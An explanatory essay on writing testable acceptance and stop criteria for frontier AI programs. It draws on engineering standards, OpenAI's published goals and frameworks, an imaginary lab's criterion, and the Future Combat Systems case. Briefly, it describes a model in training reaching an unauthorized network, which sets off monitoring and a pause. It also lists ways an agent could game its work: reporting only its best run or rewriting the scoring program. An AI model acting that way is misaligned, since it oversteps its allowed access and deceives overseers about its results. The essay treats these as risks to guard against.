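# Testable acceptance and stop criteria for frontier AI development programs

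## What acceptance and stop criteria are, and where an AI program could use them

Acceptance criteria and stop criteria are conditions that a project's leaders write down before they see its results. The work counts as done, or as fit for use, when a result meets an acceptance criterion, and it halts when events meet a stop criterion. Engineers who build spacecraft and large software systems have long used both. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, began to publish policies with similar conditions in 2023. People still disagree about how well such conditions can work in research whose outcome is unknown.

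OpenAI has a goal of this open-ended kind. In autumn 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (*OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements".

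OpenAI used "intern" to mean a system that completes "well-defined research tasks" under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. A tester would also need to know how many of the tasks the system has to finish and how much help it may have. The limit on help matters because people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks during the previous six months. The second goal, a full researcher, is even vaguer. Fortune (2026) described it as a system that could set its own research questions. Testable criteria would specify what observations in March 2028 would settle whether OpenAI had built such a system, what would show that it was fit to use, and what should make the company stop before then.

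### The terms

Engineers have fairly settled terms for such questions. The examples in the table all concern one imaginary lift in a new ten-storey office block.

| Term | Meaning | The lift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement | What a system must do or be, under stated conditions | The lift shall carry 1,000 kg from the ground floor to the tenth in 40 seconds or less. |
| Acceptance criterion | A condition, fixed before the test, that a result must meet for the work to count as done or fit for use | With 1,000 kg on board, ten runs out of ten finish within 40 seconds. |
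| Stop criterion | A condition, fixed in advance, that halts a program or part of it | If the brake slips more than 5 cm in any test, the crew stops all runs. |
| Resume condition | What someone must show before halted work may start again | A new brake holds 1,250 kg for ten minutes. |
| Baseline | The approved version of requirements, cost and schedule, against which people measure later change | In March the owner and the builder sign the drawings, the price and the opening date. |
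| Verification | Checking that the system meets its written requirements | An inspector times the loaded runs. |
| Validation | Checking that meeting the written requirements serves the actual purpose | The owner finds out whether tenants reach their desks at nine o'clock without queuing. |
| Waiver | A decision to proceed although a result misses a criterion | The owner signs for a lift that takes 43 seconds. |

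The lift can pass verification and fail validation. It could complete ten perfect runs and still leave people queuing in the morning because the architect misjudged how many arrive at once. NASA's *System Engineering Handbook* summarises verification as "Did I build the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" Software engineers have used the words more loosely. The engineering body IEEE (2008) gave two definitions of validation in its standard for test documentation. The first, checking a system against its specified requirements, is what NASA calls verification.

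IEEE also described acceptance testing as a way for a customer, user or other authorized party to decide whether to accept the system. This assumes that someone other than the developer can refuse it. An AI developer that pursues its own research goal is both builder and customer, so no one else has to agree when it declares success.

In ordinary software testing, stop criteria are paired with resume conditions. The University of Otago's *IEEE Software Test Documentation, a summary* reduces that part of a test plan to two questions: "When is it ok to stop this test for a while?" and "What will you have to do when you start again?" The second question is worth answering early, because a team that has agreed only on when to stop will end up negotiating the restart under deadline pressure.

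The frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on severe risks, is the closest thing AI developers have to such a document. It typically sets out capability thresholds (the levels of ability at which a model could help cause great harm), the tests, the safeguards, and what the company will do if the safeguards are not ready. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025.

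The wording of these policies is often looser than an engineer would accept. NASA wants every requirement written as a quantitative "shall" statement, and its checklist warns against terms that no test can verify, including "safe", "adequate", "robust", "sufficient" and "minimize". In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the central condition for releasing a dangerous model is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase that combines two of the terms on NASA's list. OpenAI can specify what counts as sufficient for a given risk, but until someone does, no test can show whether the condition is met.

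### The stages of a frontier program

A frontier model goes through pretraining, reinforcement learning, internal use and release. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people there still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Each stage has at least one point where such a decision can be made.

In pretraining, the developer trains a neural network on a very large body of text and other data until it gets good at predicting what comes next. The developer first decides whether to start a run of the planned size, and later whether to continue it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of possible company policies, suggests testing earlier or similar models before training to learn how dangerous abilities grow with size. It also suggests testing the new model during training, at checkpoints fixed in advance, and the results can lead the developer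 to pause or adjust the run.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program or using a tool, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. The model runs code during this stage and may gain access to a network it isn't authorized to use. Developers therefore have to consider what the model is doing during training as well as the model that training will produce, and they may have to decide quickly whether to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which centers on the company's two-week pause in RL training that summer, gives a usable example. When monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to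 pause the activity. By late September, the company also wanted a slower check. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run.

Then the company's own staff start using the model. Exposure is already large before release. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. At this stage a company decides who may use the model, on what scale, and with access to which systems. For models that reach its "High" level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting in ways its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use.

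Release, the decision the public sees, consists of several decisions. A company can offer a model through its own servers, later give it tools or internet access, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) for anyone to download. The UK government advised taking small or reversible steps before large or irreversible ones. A developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers if later tests reveal a problem, but it cannot recall published weights. Release can also depend on a threshold the model crossed earlier. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and tied its release to stronger safeguards.

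Companies divide development into different stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The main protections are sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) in research, alignment tests and close monitoring in internal deployment, and defenses against misuse and misalignment at scale in external deployment. It still helps to separate pretraining from RL when thinking about criteria, because a model that only predicts text gives testers much less behavior to judge than one that has begun to act. In either scheme, a criterion that applies only at release doesn't cover the earlier stages.

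### Reaching a goal, releasing a model, halting the work

Discussions of AI criteria tend to conflate three decisions: whether a program has reached its capability goal, whether a model is safe enough to release, and whether development should halt. A single test result can bear on all three. If a model completes a week of research unaided, that suggests progress toward the capability goal, but it is also a reason for more caution about release and may be grounds for halting development.

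A developer wants to meet its capability goals, and the typical error is to declare success too soon, based on tasks the developer chose or results that relied on uncounted help. A release criterion requires that serious harm be unlikely once outsiders have the model, which is harder to observe. Testers may miss a danger because they didn't try hard enough to bring out the model's full ability (called elicitation), or because a safeguard that held in the test later fails against a determined attacker. A stop criterion has to work in the middle of a project, on partial evidence, and against the wishes of people who have already invested heavily. It can be triggered too late, or developers can ignore it when it is triggered on time.

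Companies already treat release and halting as separate matters, at least in their written policies. In METR's December 2025 tally, six of the twelve companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had conditions for halting both deployment and development. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting deployment only, Magic and NVIDIA had conditions for halting development only, and Cohere had neither.

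A developer's goal can be close to its stop criterion. OpenAI's goal is an automated AI researcher, but its *Preparedness Framework* also tracks AI self-improvement as a danger. A model reaches the Critical level for that danger if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it brings about a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

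So the observation that would show the program had succeeded is close, though not identical, to the one that should stop it. OpenAI says it wants a researcher that works under human supervision, while the Critical level describes fully automated research. Somebody would have to tell the two apart in practice, probably in a hurry, and the tests give limited help. OpenAI calls the superhuman agent a leading indicator, which could give early warning, but the framework doesn't put a number on "superhuman". The speed-up does have a number, but OpenAI rightly calls it a lagging indicator. The company's example is a jump like the one from o1 to o3 in just four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. The speed-up must last "several months". If that means three, OpenAI would have gone through about three such jumps before it met the test for stopping.

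Because goals, releases and halts go wrong in such different ways, the sections below take them separately.

### Whether research can have criteria at all

The case against such criteria is that engineers can specify a lift because thousands of lifts exist, but nobody has seen an automated AI researcher or can list everything a more capable model will be able to do. A threshold protects only against abilities that somebody thought to write down. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), a paper on managing the risks of the most capable models, says they are hard to regulate partly because dangerous capabilities "can arise unexpectedly". For a similar reason, OpenAI treats safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, as something to build towards. Each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation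 or nuclear power. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft says it chose qualitative thresholds for their flexibility while the understanding of these risks is still at an early stage.

Sceptics can find support in conventional engineering too. Projects that take on new technology often run late, overspend and sometimes collapse, and NASA observes that post-mortems tend to cite "inadequate definition of requirements" as the cause. NASA doubts that this is the whole cause. Some of the trouble comes from the technology itself, and better requirements cannot remove it.

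The argument for criteria is that without them, the choice to continue falls to whoever is making decisions at the time, and in a frontier program those people have a public deadline to meet and an enormous investment behind them. The US Army's Future Combat Systems program, which began before anyone had settled its requirements, is a standard cautionary example in defense. The UK government wanted thresholds to rest on specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. A developer could then plan its response in advance and act at once, and outsiders could check that it had.

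California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so a developer has to define the next tier before its model reaches it. OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices correspond to these rules. It has also said that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress toward AI that improves itself.

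These positions conflict less than they appear to, and the UK government held both on one page. It asked for testable observations, then conceded that no set of them was likely to detect every risk reliably. It therefore proposed keeping the tests, setting some thresholds deliberately low as a buffer, and letting experts weigh forecasts and findings that no test had anticipated. That seems right as far as it goes, because an incomplete list of conditions can still stop a project in the cases it covers.

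A criterion also doesn't have to predict what a model will do. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for example, specifies what people do when they cannot tell what is going on. The sceptics' objection is therefore strongest against capability goals, which require someone to describe something that does not yet exist. It is weaker against stop criteria, because those can depend on what evidence a team has. A team can check whether it has the safety documentation for a training run without knowing what the run will produce.

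## How a vague goal is turned into a testable requirement

Suppose the managers of an AI lab set this goal for the coming year: "Build a system that can do the work of a research engineer." Research engineers at this lab write the code for experiments, run them on the lab's computers and report the results to the researcher who asked. The managers want the system because researchers currently wait three weeks for an engineer to become free. Their goal is about as vague as those real developers have announced, and a tester would not know what to test. Requirements engineers have worked on this kind of problem for decades, and their techniques can turn this goal into a criterion that a system could clearly pass or fail.

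### Nine characteristics of a good requirement

The international standard for requirements engineering is ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), which gives nine characteristics of a good requirement. *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements* (Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues, 2024) summarizes them, and the middle column below follows that summary.

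| Characteristic | Meaning | The lab's sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessary | Leaving it out would create a deficiency | Unclear. If researchers are really waiting for computer chips, more engineering won't help. |
| Appropriate | The level of detail fits, and the design stays open | Passes. The developers can build the system however they like. |
| Unambiguous | It has only one reading | Fails. "Can do" could mean once or nearly always. |
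| Complete | A reader needs no further information | Fails. It has no conditions, cost or deadline. |
| Singular | It covers one thing | Fails. The job includes coding, running experiments and reporting. |
| Feasible | The team can achieve it within its constraints, at acceptable risk | Unknown, because nobody can cost it yet. |
| Verifiable | Someone can prove, or ideally measure, that the system meets it | Fails. No observation would count against it. |
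| Correct | It represents the need accurately | Doubtful. The researchers need reliable results sooner, which isn't the same as a copy of an engineer. |
| Conforming | It follows an approved template | Fails. |

Some of these faults are visible in the wording. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) advises against "to be able to" in its *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), and the lab's "can" means the same thing. A system that finished the work only once, on its fortieth attempt, would meet a requirement worded either way. The guide also rules out escape clauses such as "where possible" and absolutes such as 100% reliability, which nobody can achieve. *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (2016) turned the standard's language criteria into automatic checks that flag suspicious words.

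Other faults can't be found from the text alone. Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models to judge engineering requirements and compared the answers with those of human experts. The best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the problems the experts had identified and wrongly flagged 11% of the sound items. The models almost always missed problems of necessity and correctness, which depend on facts about the customer, such as whether the lab is short of engineers or of chips. The standard therefore separates checking that a requirement is well formed from checking that it describes the system people want. A team can do the first check by reading the requirement, but the second requires asking the lab's researchers.

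### Inspection, analysis, demonstration and test

NASA recognises four methods of verifying that a product meets a requirement. In an inspection, someone looks at the product or its documents, for example to check that a safety pin has a red flag reading "Remove Before Flight". Analysis uses calculation or simulation to predict how a design will perform, usually because the product does not exist yet. In a demonstration, someone uses the product to show that it does what the requirement says, without collecting detailed data. NASA's example is a pilot reaching for all the controls in a mock-up cockpit. A test collects detailed data under controlled conditions, and costs the most.

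The lab will need all four verification methods. Someone can inspect the system's logs to see which files it opened, and calculate the cost of a typical request from the price of computing. A demonstration could show researchers how to hand over a request. But the managers should insist on a test for the central claim. A requirement that the system "can do the work" could be met by demonstrating one impressive experiment to the board, which would learn nothing about the other requests in the queue.

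NASA also builds a small stop criterion into verification. When a result differs from the expected one, the testers stop, write a report and find out whether the product or the test procedure was at fault.

### Putting numbers on it: Planguage

To require a test, managers have to say what the testers will count. The consultant Tom Gilb developed a specification language called Planguage for this purpose, and *How to Quantify Quality* (Gilb, 2005) sets out the steps.

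The team begins with an ambition, a plain sentence that everyone involved accepts. The lab might write, "Researchers get experiments they can rely on without waiting for an engineer." A quality like this usually has many aspects, and Gilb suggests listing five to fifteen. The lab could list speed, cost, honest reporting and how often the system interrupts people, but it starts with the share of requests the system completes.

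The lab next defines the scale, which specifies what the number means. Gilb puts placeholders in the scale for anything that people must specify each time they use it. The lab's scale is "percentage of defined [type of request] for which reviewers accept the system's result, given defined [human help]". Anyone who later quotes a percentage has to say which requests it covers and how much human help the system had. This settles one thing OpenAI left open when it described its research intern.

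The meter is the method for measuring on that scale. The lab decides that two reviewers will mark each result against a checklist without knowing whether a person or the system produced it. One scale can have several meters, so the developers might check ten results a week while they work and save the more expensive two-reviewer procedure for the end.

The team sets levels only after this. Past, Gilb's term for a benchmark, is the current level. Suppose reviewers accept 88% of the engineers' own work. Fail is the minimum, which the lab sets at 80%. Goal is the level the team commits to reach, here 90%. Wish is a level that someone would like but no one has promised, perhaps 97%.

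Gilb holds that a team can't control what it can't quantify. *Adaptation based on Tom Gilb's list*, a teaching page from Chalmers, a Swedish university, gives a related principle of his as "Bad numbers beat good words", because people can at least improve a bad number. The principle has some merit, but an example in Gilb's own article unintentionally shows that a requirement can have a scale, a meter and two levels and still set its target in the wrong direction. The scale is the percentage of delivered goods that customers return for repair or replacement. The minimum is 40% and the goal is 50%, which Gilb explains as 50% or more, so a company that reached the goal would be getting at least half of its products back.

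Glinz (2008) objects for a different reason, arguing that quantification isn't always the best solution and that a team should choose the form of each quality requirement according to its risk. For the lab, this suggests letting two researchers judge whether reports are pleasant to read, and putting the effort into measuring the share of results that are wrong.

### Writing the sentence: EARS

People who write requirements tend to write long, tangled sentences. *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, a 2009 paper by Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues at Rolls-Royce, proposes five sentence patterns to address this. Each pattern states any precondition first, then the triggering event, then what the system shall do.

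| Pattern | Form | A requirement for the lab's system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always active | The [system] shall … | The system shall log each command that it runs. |
| Event | When [event], the [system] shall … | When an experiment ends, the system shall report the result of each run. |
| State | While [state], the [system] shall … | While a training job is in progress, the system shall save a copy of the model every hour. |
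| Optional feature | Where [feature], the [system] shall … | Where the system has internet access, the system shall log each address that it contacts. |
| Unwanted behavior | If [event], then the [system] shall … | If a job has spent its computing budget, then the system shall end the job and report it as incomplete. |

Writers can combine the patterns, as in one of the jet engine examples: while the aircraft is in flight, if someone commands reverse thrust, then the control system shall keep the thrust reverser shut. Reverse thrust slows a plane after landing but could be catastrophic in the air, so the same command needs opposite responses on the ground and in flight.

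The last pattern has its own keywords because the engineers found that early requirements often omit unwanted behavior and that fixing the omission later is expensive. This pattern is also the natural form for a stop criterion. If the lab's managers sort their requirements by pattern and find none that start with "If", they haven't yet thought about what could go wrong.

The engineers tried the patterns on a section of the certification rules for aircraft engines. They counted faults of eight kinds in the original text and in their rewrite, and the rewrite had no faults of five of those kinds. They had developed the patterns on the same short text, so this is weak evidence that the patterns work as well elsewhere. One rewritten requirement still prohibits the control system from causing "unacceptable" oscillations in thrust. It is short and clear, but it can't be tested until somebody specifies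 how much oscillation is acceptable. Sentence patterns help with structure, but the numbers have to come from something like Planguage.

### Goals, subgoals and obstacles

Neither technique helps the managers find missing requirements. For that they can use goal decomposition, a method associated with the computer scientist Axel van Lamsweerde.

It starts by asking why anyone wants the goal. The managers want an artificial engineer so that researchers get reliable results sooner, and that becomes the top of a tree. Then they ask how, and split the goal into subgoals that together would achieve it:

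- Someone understands what the researcher is asking for.
- The code does what the researcher asked.
- The job finishes within its computing budget.
- The report describes what happened.
- The researcher checks the report before relying on it.
- The lab has enough chips free to run the job.

They keep splitting the goal until they can assign each subgoal to a single person, program or device. The first four subgoals go to the new system and become requirements. The system cannot control the last two, so they become assumptions about other people and machines.

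In obstacle analysis, designers go through the tree again and work out how each subgoal could fail. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026), which builds on van Lamsweerde's work with Emmanuel Letier, asks designers, "How could the system succeed functionally but fail ethically or safely?" For example, one subgoal is that the report describes what happened. The system could fail to meet it by running an experiment ten times and reporting only the best result, accidentally measuring a model on data it was trained on, or rewriting the scoring program to raise the score.

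The method offers several ways to respond to each obstacle. The lab can prevent the third obstacle by making the scoring program read-only. It can substitute a different goal or give the job to someone else, for example by having a reviewer rerun the experiment and compare the main figure. It can weaken the goal and accept a rerun that comes within 2% of the reported figure. Or it can give up the goal in some cases, and not use the system for experiments that are too expensive to rerun. Almost every condition in the finished criterion below was added to deal with an obstacle of this kind.

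The analysis finds only obstacles that somebody thinks of. Sceptics raise the same objection to thresholds, and no technique in this section removes the problem.

### What has to be true of the world

The two subgoals that the system can't control matter more than they seem to. In 1997 the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson described the relation between a system, its surroundings and its purpose in a short formula:

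S, K ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a condition that people want to hold in the world. S is the specification, which says what the system does at its boundary, where it receives inputs and produces outputs. K is knowledge about the world that holds whatever the system does. The sign ⊢ means that R follows logically from S and K together. A developer who builds a system that satisfies S has achieved R only if K is also true.

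The thrust reverser shows what happens when K is false. R is that pilots can use reverse thrust on the ground but never in the air. The control system can't detect the ground directly, so it has to rely on a signal. Suppose the engineers use wheel rotation, and write S as "enable reverse thrust when the wheels turn". K is then the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving along a runway. But on a flooded runway, the tires can slide over the water without turning. The control system still satisfies S, but the pilot has no reverse thrust. Testing the system against S wouldn't reveal this fault, because the fault is in K.

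For the lab, R is that researchers get reliable results sooner, and S is that the system completes a certain share of requests. To get from one to the other, the managers have to assume at least this much:

- Researchers are waiting for engineers and not for chips.
- Reviewers notice the errors that matter.
- The system behaves in daily use as it did in the test.
- Next year's requests resemble the ones in the test.

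If the first is false, the system could pass with a perfect score and the queue would stay as long as before. The last is the easiest to overlook. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a simple example. A developer has promised a German customer a program that tells dogs from cats correctly in 90% of pictures. The program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs, and measures 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs, and measures 86%. The first tester would accept the program and the second would reject it, though both measured correctly. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, and on that mix the program is right 90.7% of the time.

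The same thing could happen to the lab after a successful test. Suppose the system completes 95% of requests to repair or repeat an old experiment and 60% of requests for a new one. If 80% of the queue consists of repairs and repeats, it scores 88%, as good as the engineers. Once it is in service, researchers no longer have to wait, so they start asking for more ambitious work. When new experiments reach 60% of requests, the unchanged system scores 74%, which is below the minimum.

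In Planguage, Gilb lets a writer handle such assumptions by attaching a condition to a level, which is then valid only while the condition holds. In one of his examples, a minimum applies only as long as Norway stays outside the European Union. The lab can make its result conditional on the mix of requests in the same way. The assumption may still be false, but somebody is now responsible for checking it.

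### Systems that learn from examples

In Zave and Jackson's relation, S and K logically imply R. But a trained system rarely satisfies any specification every time, and requirements researchers have been working out how to handle this.

Wiesbrock notes that a failed test in an ordinary program usually leads to a faulty line of code that somebody can fix. When a neural network mistakes a cat for a dog, there is no such line, and some errors will always remain. A single failure is therefore weak evidence, and the requirement has to specify an error rate. Because the measured rate depends on the test cases, choosing them is part of the requirement, as the two testers found out.

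Wiesbrock proposes describing the operating domain, meaning the environment in which the system has to work, and attaching probabilities to it. In the main example, automatic trains, the modeler lists what a train can meet, such as kinds of track, signals and weather, divides each into classes, and estimates how often each class occurs and how the classes depend on one another. The classes should be narrow enough that the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class. Testers then draw cases in proportion to these probabilities, and calculate how many they need from the failure rate they want to establish and the risk of error they accept. The model also serves as a requirements document, because a customer who asks for 90% can use it to specify what the percentage refers to.

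An average over the whole domain can still hide unacceptable results in part of it. Wiesbrock imagines a train that is allowed to overlook a person on the tracks in at most one case in a hundred million. It overlooks dark-skinned people twice that often and light-skinned people far less often, so the average is about at the limit. The remedy is to state the requirement for each group separately. The lab should likewise state its requirement for each type of request, because an average could hide a result like its imaginary system's 60% on new experiments.

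A research lab probably can't build a full model of this sort, because nobody has statistics on all the experiments a researcher might think of, as they do on cats and dogs in Germany. The lab can instead draw requests at random from its own queue. This gives the right proportions of each kind of request without anyone having to model them, but only for past requests.

Since no list of situations will be complete, it also makes sense to specify in advance what a system does when things stop going as expected. Almohammadi and colleagues do this for agents (AI systems that act on their own), including one that reminds elderly residents to take their medicine. The agent computes a risk index between 0 and 1, which rises as it sends more prompts, as the resident answers more slowly or refuses, and as the resident's estimated trust in it declines. Below 0.6, the agent carries on, but if something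 surprising happens it takes a milder step, such as notifying a caregiver. At 0.6 or above, it must take protective action, and above a second threshold a human takes over. If a resident takes 15 seconds over a prompt that should take 5 seconds, the index is 0.27 after two unanswered prompts and 0.56 after five.

In the researchers' simulation of a frozen sensor, none of 100 runs ended in an unnoticed failure, compared with 96% for a version that reacted only to the sensor. The large gap is unsurprising, because the rival design depended entirely on the part the researchers had switched off. The threshold results are more useful. With a threshold of 0.7, all five formal safety properties held in every run, but at 0.8 two of them held in only 1% of runs.

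They also replayed 208 harmful requests from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents refuse such requests, and applied the rule to the records afterwards. Refusals by Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 84.1% to 90.9%, but five of the seven models did not improve, and the researchers had to set the severity of each category of harm by hand. A rule about when to hand over to a human evidently needs a fairly reliable agent and a good signal to start with.

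The closest precedent for the lab's problem is *JoyFrontBench*, in which Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese retailer JD.com tested AI agents that build web applications. They interviewed more than 30 practitioners and wrote an "acceptance contract" for each of 100 applications. Reviewers checked that each criterion made only one demand and would yield observable evidence, in effect testing for "singular" and "verifiable". Before any agent started, the researchers fixed which tasks were core to the user's purpose and which criteria were mandatory. The agents never saw the contracts. A core task passes if it meets all of its mandatory criteria and at least 80% of its total criteria. An application passes if all its core tasks pass in the same attempt.

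On average across five models, the agents earned 87.69% of the available task score, but only 51.52% of their attempts produced an acceptable application. One agent's financial dashboard scored 90%, but when a user entered a negative transfer amount, it silently made the amount positive and continued to the confirmation page. Such a fault is only one lost point among many in an average, but it would probably make a user stop using the dashboard.

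The acceptance rate also depended on choices unrelated to the models. On the 30 problems Qiao and colleagues used to set up the rules, the rate fell from 58% to 45% when they raised the share of criteria an application had to meet from 75% to 90%. GLM-5.3 ranked last of the five models with one set of supporting software and second with another. When a model tried the same problem three times, it passed at least once and failed at least once in nearly half of the cases. The grader was an AI model that agreed with human reviewers on 83% of individual criteria, but nobody has yet compared its verdicts on whole applications with human verdicts.

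### The finished criterion

The managers can now rewrite their sentence. In the version below, a dagger (†) marks each value judgment, a choice that measurement can't settle because it depends on what the lab wants or what risk it accepts.

| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Task population | All requests that researchers at this lab† put in the queue from January to June and that took an engineer between four hours and five days†. After the developers freeze the system, including its supporting software, a test team draws 200† requests at random. |
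| Exclusions | Requests that involve personal data†, and requests whose results nobody can rerun. If these make up more than 15%† of the queue, the lab may not describe the result as the work of a research engineer. |
| Conditions | The system receives the original request, the lab's code as it stood that day and the engineer's deadline. A researcher answers at most two questions† and gives no other help. |
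| Measure | The percentage of attempts, three per request, that pass all the mandatory items on a checklist. Reviewers write the checklists before the test. Each includes these items†: the code runs from a clean copy, a reviewer can reproduce the main figure to within 2%†, and the report lists all runs. An attempt that someone halts counts as a failure. |
| Minimum level | 80%† overall, and 70%† for each type of request. |
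| Target level | 90%† overall. |
| Human comparison | Reviewers grade the engineers' original work on the same requests with the same checklists, without knowing who did what. The system's percentage is no more than five points† below the engineers'. |
| Cost limit | Computing and researchers' time together cost at most half† of what the engineers' time cost, on average. |
| Assumption | The result is valid only while each type's share of the queue stays within ten points† of its share in the sample. |
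| Stop clause, for misbehavior | If the system contacts an address outside the approved list, then the operator shall suspend all runs within ten minutes†. |
| Resume condition | An engineer from outside the project† signs a written explanation of the cause. |
| Stop clause, for success | If the system reaches the target level, then the managers shall keep it from working on its own successor until a safety review approves†. |

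If reviewers accept 88% of the engineers' work, the human comparison requires the system to reach 83%. The 80% minimum therefore matters only if the engineers score below 85%. The system that scored 95% on repairs and 60% on new experiments would pass the overall minimum and match the engineers but still fail, because 60% is below the minimum for a single type of task. Halted attempts count as failures so that nobody gains by stopping a run that is going badly. The second stop clause exists because a lab that wants an artificial research engineer will be tempted to use it immediately to develop the next version.

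The table contains 17 daggers. Some look like technical details, such as the number 200, which depends on how large a risk of a wrong verdict the lab will accept. How much a sample of that size can prove is a separate question. The most important daggers are probably those in the first two rows, because they determine what the claim is about. With an upper limit of five days, the criterion does not cover month-long projects, which may be what people have in mind when they hear "research engineer".

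None of this makes the criterion arbitrary, because someone who thinks 80% is too low can object before the test and propose another figure, which nobody could do with the original sentence. The danger is that the lab will adjust the figures after seeing the results. Qiao and colleagues guarded against this by choosing their 80% threshold on 30 problems and fixing it before they used the other 70. The lab could do the same by testing its figures on the previous year's requests.

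## Programs that began before their requirements were settled

The imaginary lab wrote its criterion before anyone tested the system, but real programs often start before their requirements are settled, because the need is urgent and the details seem like they can wait. Public auditors followed three American programs that began this way: the Army's Future Combat Systems, the FBI's Virtual Case File and the Navy's Constellation frigate. The government cancelled the Army and FBI programs and cut the frigate order from six ships to two.

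### Future Combat Systems

After the Cold War, the US Army had heavy units that took too long to reach a war and light units that lacked firepower once they arrived. To fix this, it planned Future Combat Systems (FCS), the largest acquisition program it had ever planned, with 18 kinds of vehicles, drones, sensors and missiles linked by a wireless network. Crews were meant to survive by seeing and hitting the enemy first, so the new vehicles would need less armor and could weigh a fraction of what a tank weighs.

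RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), an after-action study that the Army requested, traces much of the trouble to the years before development began. The Army had tried out the concept in wargames, which can expose problems with an idea, but came to treat the games as proof that it worked. It then made two requirements non-negotiable. Each vehicle had to weigh less than 20 tons when ready for combat, and it had to fit into a C-130 transport plane. Experts warned that the weight limit was too close to the C-130's maximum load. The C-130 requirement and the need for real-time battlefield intelligence had the weakest technical basis of any requirements, although the whole concept depended on them.

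In 2001, the Army halved the time for writing requirements. The writers did not understand some of the technologies well enough to commit to figures, so in the first version they omitted threshold values (the minimum levels a system must reach) from many other requirements. In Gilb's terms, these requirements had no Fail level, so no test could show that a system had failed them.

The Pentagon approved full development anyway in May 2003, at a decision point called Milestone B. Its own policy called for mature technologies by then, but none of the program's 49 critical technologies was mature enough, according to *Defense Acquisitions* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

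Engineers therefore began designing vehicles to requirements that kept changing in major ways for more than two years. The requirements also conflicted. Francis (2005) told a Senate subcommittee in *Defense Acquisitions* that greater firepower could make a vehicle larger and heavier, while better protection could make it more complex and less reliable. Designers can settle such conflicts only if they know how much of each quality is enough.

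By the time of that testimony, the program had cost about $4.6 billion in nearly two years. Francis said that if everything went to plan, the program would have in 2008 the knowledge it should have had in 2003. A year after the testimony, the Army had agreed on about 11,500 requirements for how the whole force would work together, but it still had to define about 90,000 more for the individual systems.

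The Army's cost estimate had meanwhile risen by 76% to $160.7 billion, partly because the Army had added systems and four years of development. Army leaders considered the risks manageable and had started early on purpose, to help change the Army's culture. The Pentagon accepted the intent of GAO's recommendations but declined to limit its commitment to the program. RAND later judged that cost estimates for such a large and novel program are highly uncertain and open to different interpretations, so the totals deserve some caution. The direction of change is clearer. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010) used Pentagon data to compare the plans of 2003 and 2009:

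| | 2003 | 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated cost, in 2009 dollars | $89.8 billion | $159.3 billion |
| Time from Milestone B to first operational use | 7 years 6 months | 12 years 3 months |
| Lines of software code | 34 million | More than 114 million |
| Year in which critical technologies would be mature | 2006 | 2009 |
| Requirements | Undefined | Gaps remained between the requirements and the designs |

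Congress had ordered the Pentagon to decide in 2009 whether FCS should continue, which was an opportunity to write a stop criterion. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) urged the Secretary of Defense to set the criteria immediately and listed 11 things they should include. The Pentagon agreed but issued no criteria until July 2008. GAO later judged that the Pentagon had failed to carry out five of the 11. The Pentagon set no standard for software, and it held technology to the standard for a new program, although FCS would be about halfway through development. GAO marked the other six as done, two of them only because the program's cancellation had settled the question.

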